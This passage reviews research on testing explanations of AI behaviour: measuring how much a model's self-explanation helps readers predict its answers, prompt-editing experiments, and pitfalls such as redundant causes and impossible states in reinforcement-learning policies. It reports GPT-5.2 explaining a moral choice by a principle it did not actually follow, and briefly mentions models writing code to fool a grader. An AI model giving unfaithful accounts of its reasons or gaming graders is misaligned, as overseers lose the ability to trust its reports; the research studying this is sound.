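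If a reader predicts 60% of decisions correctly without an explanation and 76% with it, the gain is 0.16 / 0.40, or 40% of the possible improvement. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

They applied this to 18 language models that explained their own answers to questions about, for example, whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models predicted the answers to similar questions. The explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, but between 5% and 15% of them led all five models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

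Some of the gain did not depend on access to the model's own reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These replacements produced 88% to 95% as much gain as the originals, depending on the model family. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the small remaining advantage, and take it as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. For an explainer of another agent's policy, the more important result is that outsiders did nearly as well with only the question and the answer. They could guess which medical facts would matter to another language model.

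A reinforcement learning policy may not share that background, as the coin grid shows. Put the agent in cell 3 and the coin in each of the other six cells in turn. One reader guesses at random without an explanation, and another assumes that agents want coins. Their gains are:

| Policy and explanation | Reader who guesses | Reader who assumes agents want coins |
|---|---|---|
| A, "It wants the coin" | 100% | Undefined, because the reader was already always right |
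| B, "It wants the coin" | 33% | 0% |
| B, "It always moves right" | 100% | 100% |

Gain depends on the reader and the mix of test states as well as on the explanation. The true explanation of policy A produces no gain for a reader who already believed it. The false explanation of policy B helps a reader who guesses, because the coin is on the right in four of the six states. If the test used only the two states with the coin on the left, the false explanation's gain for that reader would be −100%.

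Random behaviour also limits the gain. The looser policy B goes right nine times in ten, so even a reader who knows this can predict only 90% of its moves. A reader who starts at 50% can therefore gain at most 80%. Mayne and colleagues estimated a similar limit for Qwen3-32B by asking it the same questions repeatedly. The estimated limit was 77.8%, but the model's explanations produced a gain of only 35.6%, so random variation accounted for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

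### Running the experiment or reading the network

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to find the cause of a language model's behaviour, looking inside the network and editing its inputs. The paper's system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt and has an investigator model look for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case. It edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs. In one case, the model Gemma kept making the same coding error, and the investigator traced it to misleading parameter names.

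The full paper, *Would this change your answer?*, defines an explanation as a claim about behaviour that such experiments can test, not as an account of the model's internal computation. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results and don't assume that the investigator's written explanations are right.

They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it saw only the original conversation, and in others it could also use one of three tools that read the tested model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result held for two tested models and three families of predictors.

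The tools' outputs nearly always included descriptions of both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other, so Claude had to guess. Šekrst and Geld warned about this gap between identifying and explaining, and closing it requires an experiment.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, and that their tools may be more useful for sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. The tools may also provide the best evidence available when nobody can design a clean experiment. Clean experiments are more often possible with a saved policy and a state made of named features.

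The experiments can also be training data. The researchers trained two language models to predict whether edits would change their own behaviour, and both improved on a type of test that the training hadn't included. Developers could try the same with a separate explainer, using the results of thousands of state edits on a policy. This training would reward the explainer for correctly predicting what changes the policy's action, which Yang and colleagues' training doesn't do.

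### Do the objections to these tests apply to policies?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of this kind are unreliable for language models that explain themselves. It is an opinion paper, but most of its objections rest on earlier experiments. Some of these objections apply only weakly to a small policy with an explicit state.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the edit. Karvonen and colleagues had to collect 30 responses to estimate a rate. But a saved policy network normally gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same state, and the experimenter can read them directly.

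Language models are also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, such as a missing comma. The state of the coin grid contains no text, but a policy may still react to a trivial change in a number. The risk is greater for policies that see images, like the CoinRun agents, because moving an object changes many pixels. The experimenter can measure this sensitivity by making edits that should have no effect and counting how often the action changes.

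Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it already knows. Some models still judge whether a text is positive or negative after researchers have deleted every word that expresses a feeling. The test still works in such cases because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation is probably wrong if it attributes the answer to certain words and the answer stays the same without them. The test also detects that Policy B ignores the coin.

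Two objections remain serious for policies. The parts of an input may not contribute independently, and an edit can produce an input that the system would never normally receive.

### Redundant causes and impossible states

Suppose an agent in cell 3 sees coins in cells 6 and 7. Its policy is to move right if it sees any coin on that side and left otherwise, so it moves right. Removing either coin alone doesn't change the action, because the other is still there. Kim and colleagues' method treats a claim as refuted if removing the supposed cause leaves the action unchanged, so it would reject each coin as a cause, even though the agent moves left when both are removed.

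The remedy is to edit features together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Crafter's 104 features make 5,356 pairs and 182,104 groups of three. A computer can run a small policy on them all, but an explainer with three tool calls per claim has to choose carefully which combinations to test. It should at least mark a claim as inconclusive, rather than refuted, when another feature could have had the same effect.

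Crafter's features also depend on one another. The state includes the agent's inventory and a record of its achievements, one of which is collecting iron. If someone adds iron to the inventory but leaves that achievement blank, the agent has iron it has never collected, which can't happen in the game. The policy wasn't trained on such states, so its action may show little about how it normally decides. Changing both features would make the state possible, but nobody could tell which of them the policy had responded to. Kim and colleagues say that explainers should treat impossible states, and edits that change several things at once, as inconclusive.

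Mayne and colleagues avoid unnatural questions by taking their variations from real data, with at most two features changed. If the coin was in cell 7 throughout training, the same precaution would prevent an experimenter from moving it, which is the one edit that separates the explanations of policy B. Yet a coin in cell 1 is possible under the rules of the grid, even though the policy was never trained on it. An experimenter should therefore exclude states that the environment could never produce, but keep possible ones that were absent from training.

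A test in an unfamiliar state still needs a control. If an agent turns left when the coin appears in cell 1, it may be reacting to the coin, or to anything new on that side. To check, the experimenter can leave the coin in cell 7 and put a grey stone in cell 1. If the agent also turns left for the stone, its response to the coin is poor evidence that it wants coins.
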